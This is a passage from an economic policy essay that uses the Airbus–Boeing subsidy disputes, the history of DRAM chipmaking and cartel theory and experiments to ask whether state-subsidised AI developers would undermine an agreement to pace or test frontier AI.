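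In October 2004 the United States terminated the agreement and brought a case against Airbus's subsidies at the WTO. Europe replied with a case against Boeing's. The United States had tolerated limited subsidies to Airbus for twelve years, and it withdrew its consent after Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries. Other causes contributed, including Boeing's wish to stop new aid for a competitor to its planned 787. Still, an AI agreement that lets followers catch up, as Amodei prefers, might come under similar strain once one does.

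The WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019 and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year later (Air Freight News). Retaliation had taken about 15 years. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, retaliation came after one period, and cooperation lasted if δ, the weight on the next period, was at least 1/2. If retaliation takes n periods, the breach pays 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes

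δⁿ ≥ 1/2.

With one-year periods and a 15-year delay, a government does better by breaking the agreement if δ, the weight it gives next year relative to this year, is below about 0.95. There were only two parties here, so a shortage of reliable information and prompt penalties was enough to make cooperation fail, even without a crowded market.

### The truce and the loan that threatens it

The United States and the European Union suspended their tariffs for five years in June 2021. Each also said it intended to finance its manufacturer only on market terms and to make the results of fully government-funded research widely available (USTR 2021). An annex on "non-market" practices, chiefly China's, provides for sharing information about subsidies and coordinating investment screening. Worry about COMAC seems to have helped the two subsidised rivals reach a truce, but it did not bring COMAC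 into an agreement. Worry about Chinese AI might similarly help allied developers reach an agreement.

A month before the truce was due to expire, neither side had announced an extension (Euronews (2026)). In July 2026 the European Commission kept its tariffs suspended, subject to review, because the United States had not restored its own (Gafta (2026)). But on 29 June the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, had announced up to €3 billion for Airbus's research and development and signed a first loan of €1 billion (EIB (2026)). Boeing asked the US government to obtain the details.

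In October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office still had none and that the loan risked violating the truce. The EU rejected the accusation and said it remained "fully committed" to the 2021 deal, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). Marc Busch, a trade specialist at Georgetown University, told Fortune there was "no way Europe backs away from this one", partly because Airbus provides 135,000 European jobs (Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). Greer has also linked the dispute to technology policy, citing the Airbus loan alongside European fines on Google as evidence that the EU targets successful American companies (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*).

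The dispute supports the claim that states defend the companies they subsidise. It also shows how a quarrel over subsidies could weaken a safety agreement between governments even if every developer complied with it.

### Why the rivals accepted the same safety rules

Before an airline can fly a new type of airliner, a regulator has to certify that the design meets its safety rules. The 1944 Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the issuing country meets common minimum standards. Regulators in the United States and Europe also review new foreign designs themselves, usually relying on much of the home regulator's work.

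Airbus had to satisfy the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to sell in the world's largest market. Its shareholders' governments could finance it but couldn't exempt it from American rules, which the FAA could apply without their consent. The FAA certified the A300 in May 1974, the month it entered service with Air France and more than three years before an American airline flew it. Bombardier likewise obtained American and European certificates for the C Series in 2016, while Quebec was paying to keep the programme going.

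Crashes also gave manufacturers a reason to cooperate. They are public, investigators can usually recover the flight recorders, and airlines soon learn which design was at fault. Certification doesn't limit how many aircraft a company may sell or how soon it may start on the next one, so Airbus could comply while still trying to overtake Boeing. The 1992 agreement also kept safety separate from its trade rules. An annex restricted government pressure on airlines' choice of aircraft, but did not count decisions about safety and the environment as improper pressure.

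The prospect of access to foreign markets has less influence over a company with a large protected market at home. China's regulator certified the C919 in 2022, and Chinese state-owned airlines could then fly it on domestic routes without American or European approval. COMAC still wants European approval, which the head of the EU's aviation safety agency said in 2025 would take another three to six years. Unlike Airbus in 1974, COMAC has a home market large enough to sustain it during the wait.

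Aircraft safety rules also existed before Airbus did. The company joined a system with established tests and experienced inspectors, so it never had the chance to bargain over whether there should be one. Mistral and Cohere, by contrast, can object to proposed AI rules while governments are still deciding what to require.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because that would be quicker than designing a new aircraft.

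The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically and could act on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and worked to avoid a requirement for simulator training, because that would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

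Competition was part of the cause of the 737 MAX crashes. The House transportation committee, which investigated them, reported in 2020 that pressure to keep up with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. But launch aid was at most a distant cause, because Airbus was a large and established company by 2010. An unsubsidised rival as good as Airbus would have put Boeing under the same pressure.

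An earlier disaster supports that reading. In June 1972 a badly designed cargo door blew off a DC-10 in flight. McDonnell Douglas was then competing closely with Lockheed, and the FAA accepted an informal promise of repairs instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 another DC-10's cargo door failed near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Airbus had not yet delivered an aircraft. Close competition can evidently weaken safety work whether or not a government subsidises the competitor.

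Weak oversight by the FAA was the other part of the cause. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees, and the House committee found that some of Boeing's authorised employees had failed to pass important information to the agency. Foreign regulators had relied heavily on American certification, so the FAA's mistake affected every country that accepted its decision. Common standards make it harder for one country to weaken its rules for a national champion, but they can also make every country dependent on a single regulator.

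Foreign regulators limited the damage because they could still act on their own. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the EU followed a day later. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019 and kept it grounded for 20 months. Anthropic's embedded evaluators would come from outside the company, unlike Boeing's authorised employees, but only a regulator with powers similar to those of the aviation regulators could stop a release Anthropic wanted.

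### Which parts of the comparison hold for AI

Aircraft and AI models both cost a great deal to develop and much less to copy or sell again. This favours a few large producers, and subsidies to weaker ones may end in takeovers, as Bombardier's did. But an AI developer can start from a competitor's downloadable model or train on its outputs, while an aircraft manufacturer can't build on a rival's airliner as easily. AI could therefore support more producers near the frontier than aviation does, so the fall from four aircraft manufacturers to two is weak evidence that subsidised AI developers will also disappear.

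An agreement to limit the pace of AI development resembles the aircraft subsidy agreements more than it resembles airworthiness rules. Pacing and subsidy agreements both ask competitors to give up an advantage, and both are hard to verify. An AI developer could hide a training run much as governments could hide aid to aircraft makers in research contracts. Airworthiness rules are more like a shared testing standard, which does less to stop a trailing developer from catching up. Aviation therefore gives some reason to expect that Mistral or Cohere would accept tests of finished models more readily than limits on how fast they develop them.

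The aircraft case gives much less reason to expect that the tests would work for AI. Regulators know which failures bring down aircraft because they have investigated crashes for decades, and an airliner's design stays much the same for years. AI developers release new models every few months, and researchers don't yet agree on how to test for some of the worst dangers. Some AI failures may also go unnoticed, such as the theft of a model or its use in an attack that investigators never trace back to it.

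Governments also have less control over access to AI than to airliners. They can ground an airliner and stop its owner from using their airports. They could similarly block a company from selling access to a model on its own servers, which matters for the conditions they might attach to subsidies. But they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so for an open-weight developer such as Mistral, any test would have to come before release.

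## What chip subsidies did to rivals and to industry agreements

Japan, South Korea and China have each helped domestic companies enter the memory chip market, so the industry shows what happens over several rounds of state-backed entry. The number of significant producers fell from nine around 1980 to three in 2013, and has since risen to four. These rivals and their governments also made agreements with one another, including one on prices that ran into trouble within months and one on greenhouse gases that exceeded its target.

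The chips are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds the data a computer is working on. One company's DRAM can usually replace another's, so producers compete mainly on cost.

### Japan's research project and the American exit

In 1975, American companies that made chips for sale supplied the whole US market for DRAM, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. From 1976 to 1980, Japan's trade ministry co-financed a joint research programme, the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project, to help Japanese companies catch up. Its members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The budget was about ¥70 billion, then roughly $300 million. The government provided about 40 percent of it as loans to be repaid from any resulting profits.

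The project narrowed a gap without adding a competitor, since all five members already made chips. In *Market Access and International Competition* (1986), Baldwin and Krugman count about fourteen producers of the 16K chip, the main DRAM generation of 1977–83. Nine of them, six American and three Japanese, each had more than 5 percent of world production. Japanese companies then dominated the next generation, the 64K chip.

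In 1985 DRAM prices fell to as little as a tenth of what they had been a year earlier. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, left the business that year. By the end of 1986 only two American companies, Texas Instruments and Micron, still made DRAM for sale to others.

The VLSI subsidy was probably not the main cause. Baldwin and Krugman call the government's support for the project "modest" and consider Japanese firms' advantage in their home market more important. American companies had 88 percent of their own home market for 16K chips and 72 percent of the market in third countries, but only about 13 percent in Japan. Chips cost little to ship, so this difference suggests that Japanese buyers favoured domestic suppliers, perhaps with their government's encouragement.

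### How a protected market added rivals

A closed home market can help exporters because chipmakers learn by producing. When a factory starts making a new chip, as many as 95 percent may not work. That share falls as engineers correct the details, so a company with guaranteed customers at home gains experience and can then sell more cheaply abroad.

Baldwin and Krugman built a model of this process in which each company chooses its capacity at the start of a chip generation, produces more as it gains experience, and sells everything it makes. They estimated that American companies would have had about 6 percent lower costs than Japanese companies at equal output. To reproduce the small American share in Japan, they had to assume a hidden barrier equivalent to a 26 percent tariff. They then changed the barriers and let companies enter the market until another entrant would lose money.

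| Trade policy in the model | American producers | Japanese producers | Average price in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's market partly closed, as in 1978–83 | 6 | 3 | $1.47 |
| Both markets open | 7 | 0 | $1.37 |
| Both markets closed | 7 | 5 | $2.19 |

In the model, protection in one country raised the number of producers from seven to nine, and protection in both raised it to twelve. Governments that reserve contracts for their own AI developers could similarly increase the number of developers, at least if developers improve their models by serving customers. The buyers would pay for this increase, as Japanese buyers did in the model.

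The model does not easily account for the number of rivals. On its estimates of demand and learning, a single market could support only about two profitable companies if each took the others' output as given. To explain why six large American producers existed, Baldwin and Krugman had to assume much weaker competition, which they themselves doubted. They suggested that learning might favour large producers less than they had assumed, or that companies accepted losses on memory because making it taught them to make other chips. The later history of DRAM suggests that the market could not support so many producers for long.

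### The 1986 agreement and its Korean outsiders

In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement on semiconductors. Japan would monitor its chipmakers' costs and export prices to stop them from selling below cost in the United States and other countries. The US government set a minimum price for each Japanese company, based on that company's costs. A side letter recorded an American expectation that foreign companies would win more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years.

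The US government concluded that Japan was not complying, and in April 1987 it imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. It lifted some of them later that year as prices rose. Retaliation had taken seven months, compared with 15 years in the aircraft dispute. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a government facing a seven-month delay keeps the agreement if it gives next year at least 0.3 times the weight of this year. With a 15-year delay, the threshold is 0.95. The threat seems to have worked between the two parties. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market passed 20 percent at the end of 1992, about a year later than the side letter had envisaged.

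The agreement did not bind South Korea, where Samsung had begun making DRAM in the early 1980s and Hyundai and Goldstar had followed. Suppose a Japanese company may not sell a chip for less than $2.50, and a Korean company can make the same chip for $2. The Korean company can charge $2.40, take the customer and still earn 40 cents. The price floor thus gave companies outside the agreement customers and the profits to build their next factories. By the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer. The United States and Japan dropped the company-specific price floors when they renewed the agreement in 1991.

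State help had brought South Korean chipmakers close enough to take advantage of this. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) describe in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* how South Korea protected its home market, built an industrial estate for chipmakers and set up a public research institute. The government paid for most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s. The chipmakers also had at least 22 technology alliances with foreign firms, most of them American, between 1983 and 1985. Japanese companies shared much less technology because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

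The Korean case is the closest historical match to the fear about subsidised AI developers, because two leaders restrained themselves and a state-backed follower outside their agreement gained. One difference is that the price floor directly raised the follower's income. An AI slowdown would give Mistral or Cohere time to catch up, but it would raise their income only if customers bought from them instead of waiting for the leaders' next models.

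The two governments' price agreement also drew a complaint from the European Community, which said Japan's monitoring raised the price of chips sold in Europe. In 1988 a panel of the world trade body GATT ruled against the monitoring of those exports. European developers make a similar complaint about the American laboratories' pacing plan, although that plan, unlike the price agreement, is not openly meant to protect companies' income.

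### From ten producers to three

Korean entry crowded the market for about a decade. Each new generation of chips then needed a more expensive factory, and companies that fell behind when prices were low could not afford one. Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998. Hyundai's chip business took over a Korean rival's in 1999 and later became SK Hynix. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses into Elpida, which then took over Mitsubishi's.

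Governments delayed some of these exits. State-controlled banks helped rescue Hynix in 2001 and 2002, and the United States and the European Union responded by imposing duties on its chips. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in January 2009 after attempts to arrange a rescue with public money failed. Japan supported Elpida in 2009, but it went bankrupt three years later. Micron bought it in 2013, so factories that taxpayers had helped to keep open went to a larger rival, as Bombardier's jet did. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron then had more than 90 percent of the market.

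During this shake-out the producers also secretly agreed to fix DRAM prices. Between 2004 and 2006 Samsung, Hynix, Infineon (Qimonda's former parent) and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States and paid fines totalling about $730 million. In 2010 the European Commission found that ten producers had taken part between July 1998 and June 2002. It fined nine of them and spared Micron, which had reported the cartel.

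The ten members came from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. They coordinated for four years, longer than cartel theory might predict for such a large group, and state support for Hynix didn't stop them. However, their agreement was much more attractive than a pacing agreement would be, because every member expected it to raise profits straight away. It also had limited power over prices, which still collapsed in 2001.

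### China's state-backed producer

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was founded in 2016 in the eastern Chinese city of Hefei. Private investors thought DRAM too risky, so the city government took an 80 percent stake in the first phase of the factory, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China's Hefei model spawned chipmaker's multibillion-dollar IPO plan*. The company started with patents from the bankrupt Qimonda and took almost a decade to make a profit, as SemiAnalysis reports in *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM*. It launched its first product in 2019. State-owned shareholders still held 36.29 percent of the company before it sold shares to the public in July 2026, according to The Standard's *What is CXMT and how did it become China's DRAM champion*.

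The difference state money made is unusually clear here, because private investors had refused to fund CXMT and few companies could have survived so many years of losses without a patient owner. CXMT probably would not exist without that money, whereas Mistral's public investors joined others who were willing to invest.

CXMT had 9 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Samsung had 38 percent, SK Hynix 29 percent and Micron 21 percent, according to the Korean report *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). CXMT's revenue for the quarter was 118.7 billion yuan (about $17 billion). That was more than its combined revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025, as estimated from the research spending that Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) gives as a share of revenue.

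Much of this success came from a memory shortage. Demand from AI data centres pushed up prices, and the three leaders concentrated on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and which is more profitable. CXMT filled the gap they left in ordinary DRAM. 박 reports a forecast that CXMT's share could fall again as the leaders sell more of their newest high-bandwidth memory. CXMT is now a major producer but has not caught up in the most advanced part of the market.

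State support may also keep weak memory-chip makers in business through the next price war. Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul, argues in *中 CXMT, D램 점유율 10%로 ‘껑충’…삼성·SK 빈틈 파고들었다* (권, 2026) that price wars used to remove weak producers because they ran out of cash within a few quarters, but that Chinese companies with public and private backing can now keep investing through their losses. CXMT had a gross margin of almost 90 percent in late 2026, so it would take a fall in prices to test this argument.

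### Learning that crosses borders

Subsidies can also help companies that don't receive them. Goldberg and colleagues studied chips that foundries, factories working to order, made for other companies between 2004 and 2019. They left out memory chips, so their estimates apply to DRAM only by analogy. They modelled a producer's cost as proportional to

H^(−0.36),

where H is its accumulated experience. Doubling H multiplies the cost by about 0.78, a fall of 22 percent. Experience includes what the foundry has made itself and, at a lower weight, what others have made. A unit of the same technology made in another country counts for 0.14 of a unit made at home, so a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own production.

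The rest of the world produces a great deal, however. If foreign foundries have made 100 million units, a newcomer starts with as much experience as if it had made 14 million itself. Goldberg and colleagues infer this effect mainly from prices, because late entrants charged less at the start than the pioneers had. They can't rule out that the lower prices reflect temporary subsidies for new production.

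They suggest that knowledge spreads through customers, equipment suppliers, licences and engineers who change jobs. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They also found that China's subsidies were not unusually large for the size of its market, and China still trailed the leaders. Access to technology may therefore explain who catches up better than the size of subsidies does.

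If AI works similarly, a subsidy to one developer could bring several others closer to the frontier, especially if it publishes its models and methods. The leaders can limit this by keeping their methods secret and blocking distillation, much as chip companies can refuse licences. Goldberg and colleagues had not yet simulated several countries subsidising at once, so their estimates can't show whether that leaves more producers or fewer.

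### How long the extra rivals last

The effect of subsidies on the number of DRAM producers depends on when one counts.

| Period | Significant producers | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–83 | 9 | Japanese companies were catching up with American ones |
| Late 1980s | About 10 | Most American companies had left and Korean ones were entering |
| 1998–2002 | About 10 | Mergers had begun in Japan and South Korea |
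| 2013 | 3 | Qimonda and Elpida had failed |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4 | CXMT had reached 9 percent of revenue |

Market shares show the same change. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each company's share. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. Baldwin and Krugman's total for the 16K chip was 0.099, equivalent to about ten equal companies. Shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* give the equivalent of 3.2 companies in the second quarter of 2025, and CXMT's growth raised this to about 3.6 by the third quarter of 2026. The older figure covers a single generation of chips and counts units instead of revenue, but these differences in method can't account for so large a gap.

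State support first added Japanese and Korean competitors, whose lower costs later drove others out. Rising factory costs would have forced out some producers anyway, so subsidies only partly explain the exits. About thirty years passed between Samsung's entry and the takeover of Elpida. AI companies may rise and fall faster, but Amodei wants an agreement within months or a few years. Negotiators would therefore have to deal with many competing companies, because any later exits would come too late to help them.

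### An emissions pledge that held

Chipmakers etch circuits and clean equipment with perfluorocompounds (PFCs), which are very potent greenhouse gases. In April 1999 the World Semiconductor Council, a body of national and regional industry associations, pledged to cut its members' PFC emissions to at least 10 percent below their 1995 level by the end of 2010. The associations represented companies in the United States, Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan that together made more than 90 percent of the world's semiconductors, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *International Activities*.

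The Council allowed later baselines for industries that had started later. Korean and Taiwanese companies had used very little of these gases in 1995, so a 1995 baseline would have put them at a disadvantage. South Korea used 1997 instead, and Taiwan used the average of 1997 and 1999.

In the United States, the industry association signed for 21 manufacturers, according to the EPA. The EPA's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the association sets out how they would measure progress:

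1. Each company estimated its emissions every year with an agreed international method, and explained in writing how it had done so.
2. A third party collected the estimates and published only the total, because a company's own figure might help its competitors.
3. The EPA could inspect the individual estimates and explanations with the companies' names removed.

Nobody could enforce the agreement, and either side could end it without penalty. Even so, the Council's members cut their emissions by 32 percent, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011). They changed their processes to use the gases more efficiently and installed equipment to destroy what was left. Japan's industry cut its emissions by 50.6 percent, according to its association, JEITA. The pledge also survived the American and European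 duties on Hynix in 2003, so a dispute over subsidies does not necessarily end cooperation on other issues.

The pledge probably succeeded partly because it cost companies little. Using less gas saved money, and the pledge, like aircraft certification, left companies free to compete. The EPA and the American association had expected the target to be "very challenging" and warned that companies might need to invest substantially. The cut was three times as large as promised, which suggests that the target was easier than they had feared, and some of the reduction might have happened without a pledge.

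The emissions were also fairly easy to estimate from each factory's gas use and installed equipment. Five associations could negotiate for dozens of companies. The EPA's *PFC Emission Reduction Partnership for the Semiconductor Industry* (2002) notes that the target applied to the associations, not to individual companies. One company's failure therefore did not break the agreement if others did better.

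Outsiders were still a danger. The EPA observed that production was moving to China, Malaysia and Singapore, whose industries had made no such pledge. The Council admitted the association of the largest, China, in 2006 or 2007. It later missed its second target. The World Semiconductor Council's *22nd WSC Joint Statement* (2018) gives that target as a 30 percent cut in emissions per square centimetre of silicon from 2010 to 2020. The actual cut was 22.9 percent, according to I-Connect007's *Global Semiconductor Industry Meets to Discuss Challenges and Ambitions Beyond the Pandemic*. Such a target also lets total emissions grow. If production rises by half while emissions per unit fall by 22.9 percent, the total rises by about 16 percent. China's entry may have made the second target harder to reach, but the Council had also changed the measure, so the results for the two targets are hard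 to compare.

The six associations still work together despite years of export controls. Their delegations, including the Chinese and American ones, met in Geneva in June 2026 and reaffirmed a target for 2030 (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). Antitrust lawyers attended the whole meeting. AI companies could use a similar arrangement to discuss testing methods, though an agreement to limit the speed of development would still need an antitrust waiver.

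The emissions pledge, like airworthiness rules, is a better guide to testing AI models than to pacing their development, which is more like the 1986 price agreement. Even for testing, the pledge's industry-wide total would not work. It let one chipmaker's deep cut make up for another's excess emissions, but an AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon is dangerous however safe the other models are.

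## Does a larger number of firms make agreements break?

The memory-chip industry provides evidence on both sides. Ten producers fixed prices for four years, but a few Korean outsiders were enough to undermine the price agreement between the United States and Japan. Economists have studied the general question for decades, mainly by asking when rival companies can keep prices high together. In theory, every extra firm makes cheating more tempting. Experiments confirm this when the players can't talk to each other, but the number of members is a poor predictor of which real cartels succeed.

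### How the threshold rises with the number of firms

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and customers buy from whichever is cheapest. The firms agree on a high price and share a total profit of π in each period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of π once. The others then start a price war, and nobody earns a profit again. Keeping the agreement pays if

(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π,

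which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, where δ is again the weight a party gives to the next period. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, explain why the threshold rises. With more firms, each gets a smaller share of the joint profit and so has less to lose from a price war. It also has more rivals whose customers it can take.

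Numbers matter less if firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. A firm that cheats by producing more pushes the price down, so it can't take the whole market. In the simplest version, the price minus the cost of production equals 1 minus total output. Each firm then earns 1/(4n) under the agreement, 1/(n + 1)² under normal competition and (n + 1)²/(16n²) in the period when it cheats. By the same calculation as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the critical discount factor is

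(n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

| Number of firms | Threshold when firms set prices | Threshold when firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The price column better fits a race in which one developer can take everything, and the quantity column better fits a market in which several developers keep their own customers. In both columns, the first few added firms raise the threshold most. Four large American laboratories already compete near the frontier, so a subsidy that created a fifth of similar strength would raise the threshold by only 0.05 in the price column or 0.03 in the quantity column.

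### Slow detection and a contest that ends

These thresholds are easy to meet. If firms discount the future by 10 percent a year and can respond to a breach within a month, then under the price formula as many as 126 firms could keep an agreement. Cartels that large are very rare, so other obstacles must matter more.

Agreements are harder to sustain when firms are slow to respond to a breach, as in the aircraft dispute. If the others take T periods to respond, the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Agreements are also harder to sustain when the contest might end. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms and a probability ρ, in each period, of an innovation that drives the losers out of the market. Future profits then count for less because they may never arrive, and the threshold for δ rises from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − ρ)). The same reasoning for n firms gives (1 − 1/n)/(1 − ρ).

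The table shows the largest number of firms that could keep the agreement when both obstacles apply, again with a discount rate of 10 percent a year.

| | Others respond after a month | Others respond after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The contest never ends | 126 | 11 |
| 5 percent chance each month that it ends | 17 | None, not even 2 |

If developers take a year to respond to a breach, and the contest may well end within that year, even two can't sustain an agreement, so a subsidy that adds a third does no further damage. If they respond within a month, an agreement can survive with several more developers. The number of developers therefore matters most between these two cases, where an agreement is only just sustainable.

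The calculation probably overstates how well AI agreements would hold. In the model of Ivaldi and colleagues, cheating does not change a firm's chance of making the decisive innovation, whereas an AI developer would break a pacing agreement in order to improve that chance.

Expected entry can also weaken an agreement before anyone has entered. Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that in each future period a newcomer appears with probability μ and wipes out that period's profit. Two incumbents then need a discount factor of at least 1/(2 − μ) to sustain an agreement, which is 0.50 if entry is impossible and 0.67 if its probability is one half. They have less reason to protect profits that a newcomer may soon take away. A government that announced a large catch-up programme could have a similar effect on the leading laboratories if they expected its developer to catch up, even if it never did.

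### Catching the cheat

The formulas above assume that firms eventually detect a breach. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that detecting cheating is the main problem for any group of colluding firms. If they can't see each other's prices, they have to infer cheating from the customers they lose, and some customers would have left anyway.

Stigler calculated how much extra business a secret price-cutter could win before its rivals became suspicious. In one example, a market has 100 regular buyers, each with a 90 percent chance of staying with its supplier. With two sellers, the price-cutter can safely increase its sales by about 4 percent. With ten sellers, it can take about 5 percent from each of its nine rivals, for a total of roughly 50 percent. The gain from each rival hardly changes, but the total grows with the number of rivals.

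Sharing information recovers much of the loss. If the nine rivals pool their records, the cheat's safe gain falls from about 50 percent to 29 percent. The pool is less reliable if the cheat is one of its members, which is a reason to have an independent body collect the information. Ivaldi and colleagues note that figures for individual firms reveal a cheat more easily than industry totals do, so what that body reports also matters. Only totals were published under the chipmakers' emissions pledge, so a company that broke it would have been hard to identify.

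Firms can't always tell whether a rival has cheated. In another model that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, each of two firms sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes disappears by chance. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether demand disappeared or its rival cut prices. It has to start a price war in either case, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. The firms therefore have price wars even when neither has cheated, and if demand disappears more than half the time, they can't collude at all. AI developers would face the same difficulty when a competitor suddenly improved, because it might have broken a speed limit or found a better method within the rules.

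Stigler's own evidence on the number of rivals was mixed. Advertising rates were about 10 percent lower in American towns with two evening newspapers than in towns with one, after he allowed for circulation. Among 345 radio stations, doubling the number of stations in a county was associated with rates only about 5 percent lower, and the estimate was imprecise. Across 17 industries, profits seemed to rise with concentration only where the four largest firms produced more than about 80 percent of output.

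### Who joins in the first place

Even if inspectors could detect every breach of an agreement and courts could punish it, a firm might prefer to stay out of the agreement and let the others hold back. Selten's *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* (1973) studies this problem by assuming that nobody can break an agreement once they have signed it. In the model, firms first decide whether to take part in negotiations, without knowing what the others will do. Those that take part can then agree on binding limits to their output.

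If all n firms join the agreement, each earns 1/(4n), as in the quantity model above. If one stays out, the others still limit their combined output to 1/2, and the outsider's best response is to produce 1/4. The price margin is then 1/4, so the outsider earns 1/16. With four firms, each member also earns 1/16, so none gains by leaving. With five, each member earns 1/20, so a firm earns more by staying out.

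Selten found that a cartel always forms when there are two, three or four firms. The chance of a cartel falls to 22 percent with five firms and about 1 percent with six. He therefore counted four firms as few and six as many, although he expected the dividing line to depend on costs and demand.

The sudden collapse depends on the firms being identical. With five firms, each member of a four-firm cartel earns 0.0312, compared with 0.0278 if there is no cartel, so the four would rather tolerate an outsider than have no agreement. But the outsider earns 0.0625, so each of the four would rather be the outsider, and the model doesn't determine which firm that will be.

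AI developers aren't identical, and everyone can see roughly who is behind. Amodei's preferred rule would restrain the leaders and exempt the followers, so it would be clear in advance who stays outside the agreement. The rule could hold even with many developers, as long as the followers were still clearly behind. If a subsidy brought one of them level with the leaders, it would no longer be clear who has to hold back.

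Countries face a similar choice over treaties, since no world government can make them sign or comply. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) compared two models of such treaties and found that the treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. His *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) showed that the limit on numbers depends on the problem, since three countries are too many for some problems and 200 are not too many for others. But nearly all countries can sustain a treaty only when there is little to gain from cooperation.

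Suppose there are ten countries, and when one of them exercises restraint, it loses 1 and every country, itself included, gains b.

- **Large benefits (b = 0.4).** Three signatories gain 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 each. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop, so all three stay. A fourth country gets 1.2 by staying out and only 0.6 by joining. The treaty therefore has three members and produces a total gain of 9, when full cooperation would produce 30.
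- **Small benefits (b = 0.11).** Nine signatories would each lose slightly, so the treaty needs all ten. Each gains 0.1, and the total gain is 1.

An eleventh country would stay out of the treaty with large benefits, and the same three countries would still find it worthwhile to sign. This supports the view that subsidised followers are irrelevant, but only if the newcomer does not harm the signatories. A developer that used the slowdown to overtake them would reduce their gain from restraint, which is only 0.2, so even a small loss could make signing no longer worthwhile.

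### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary the number of firms and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with real industries. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reviews earlier experiments in which participants played firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. It also reports new experiments with markets of two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. It compares total output with the level at which no firm could gain by changing only its own output.

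| Number of firms | What Huck and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 2 | Some collusion |
| 3 | Output usually at about the competitive benchmark |
| 4 or 5 | No collusion; output at or above the benchmark, and in some markets far above it |

The quantity formula does not predict such an early collapse, since its threshold rises only from 0.53 with two firms to 0.61 with four. More practice does not seem to help larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let participants play for 1,200 periods and concluded that "four remain many". *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes several other studies with similar results, the earliest from 1963, although some of the differences were slight.

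In all these results, participants could coordinate only through their choices. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had participants set prices in markets with different numbers of firms, with and without the chance to talk. Talking raised profits for every number of firms, and most for medium-sized groups. Pairs could collude to some extent without talking, and the largest groups gained less from it. Normann told a seminar that year that participants also kept colluding after the experimenters stopped letting them talk.

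Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, repeated the comparison in markets where firms chose quantities, with and without written messages between them. Two firms colluded more easily than four or six when they could not send messages. When they could, the number of firms made no significant difference, even though the messages were not binding.

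Leaders of AI companies can talk to each other as far as competition law allows, so the experiments that let participants talk are the better guide. They suggest that six developers could reach an understanding about as well as two. However, the participants didn't have to hide anything from a regulator or worry that a competitor would put them out of business for good. They also shared the goal of higher profit, whereas Mistral and Cohere dispute that a slowdown is desirable.

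### How long real cartels last

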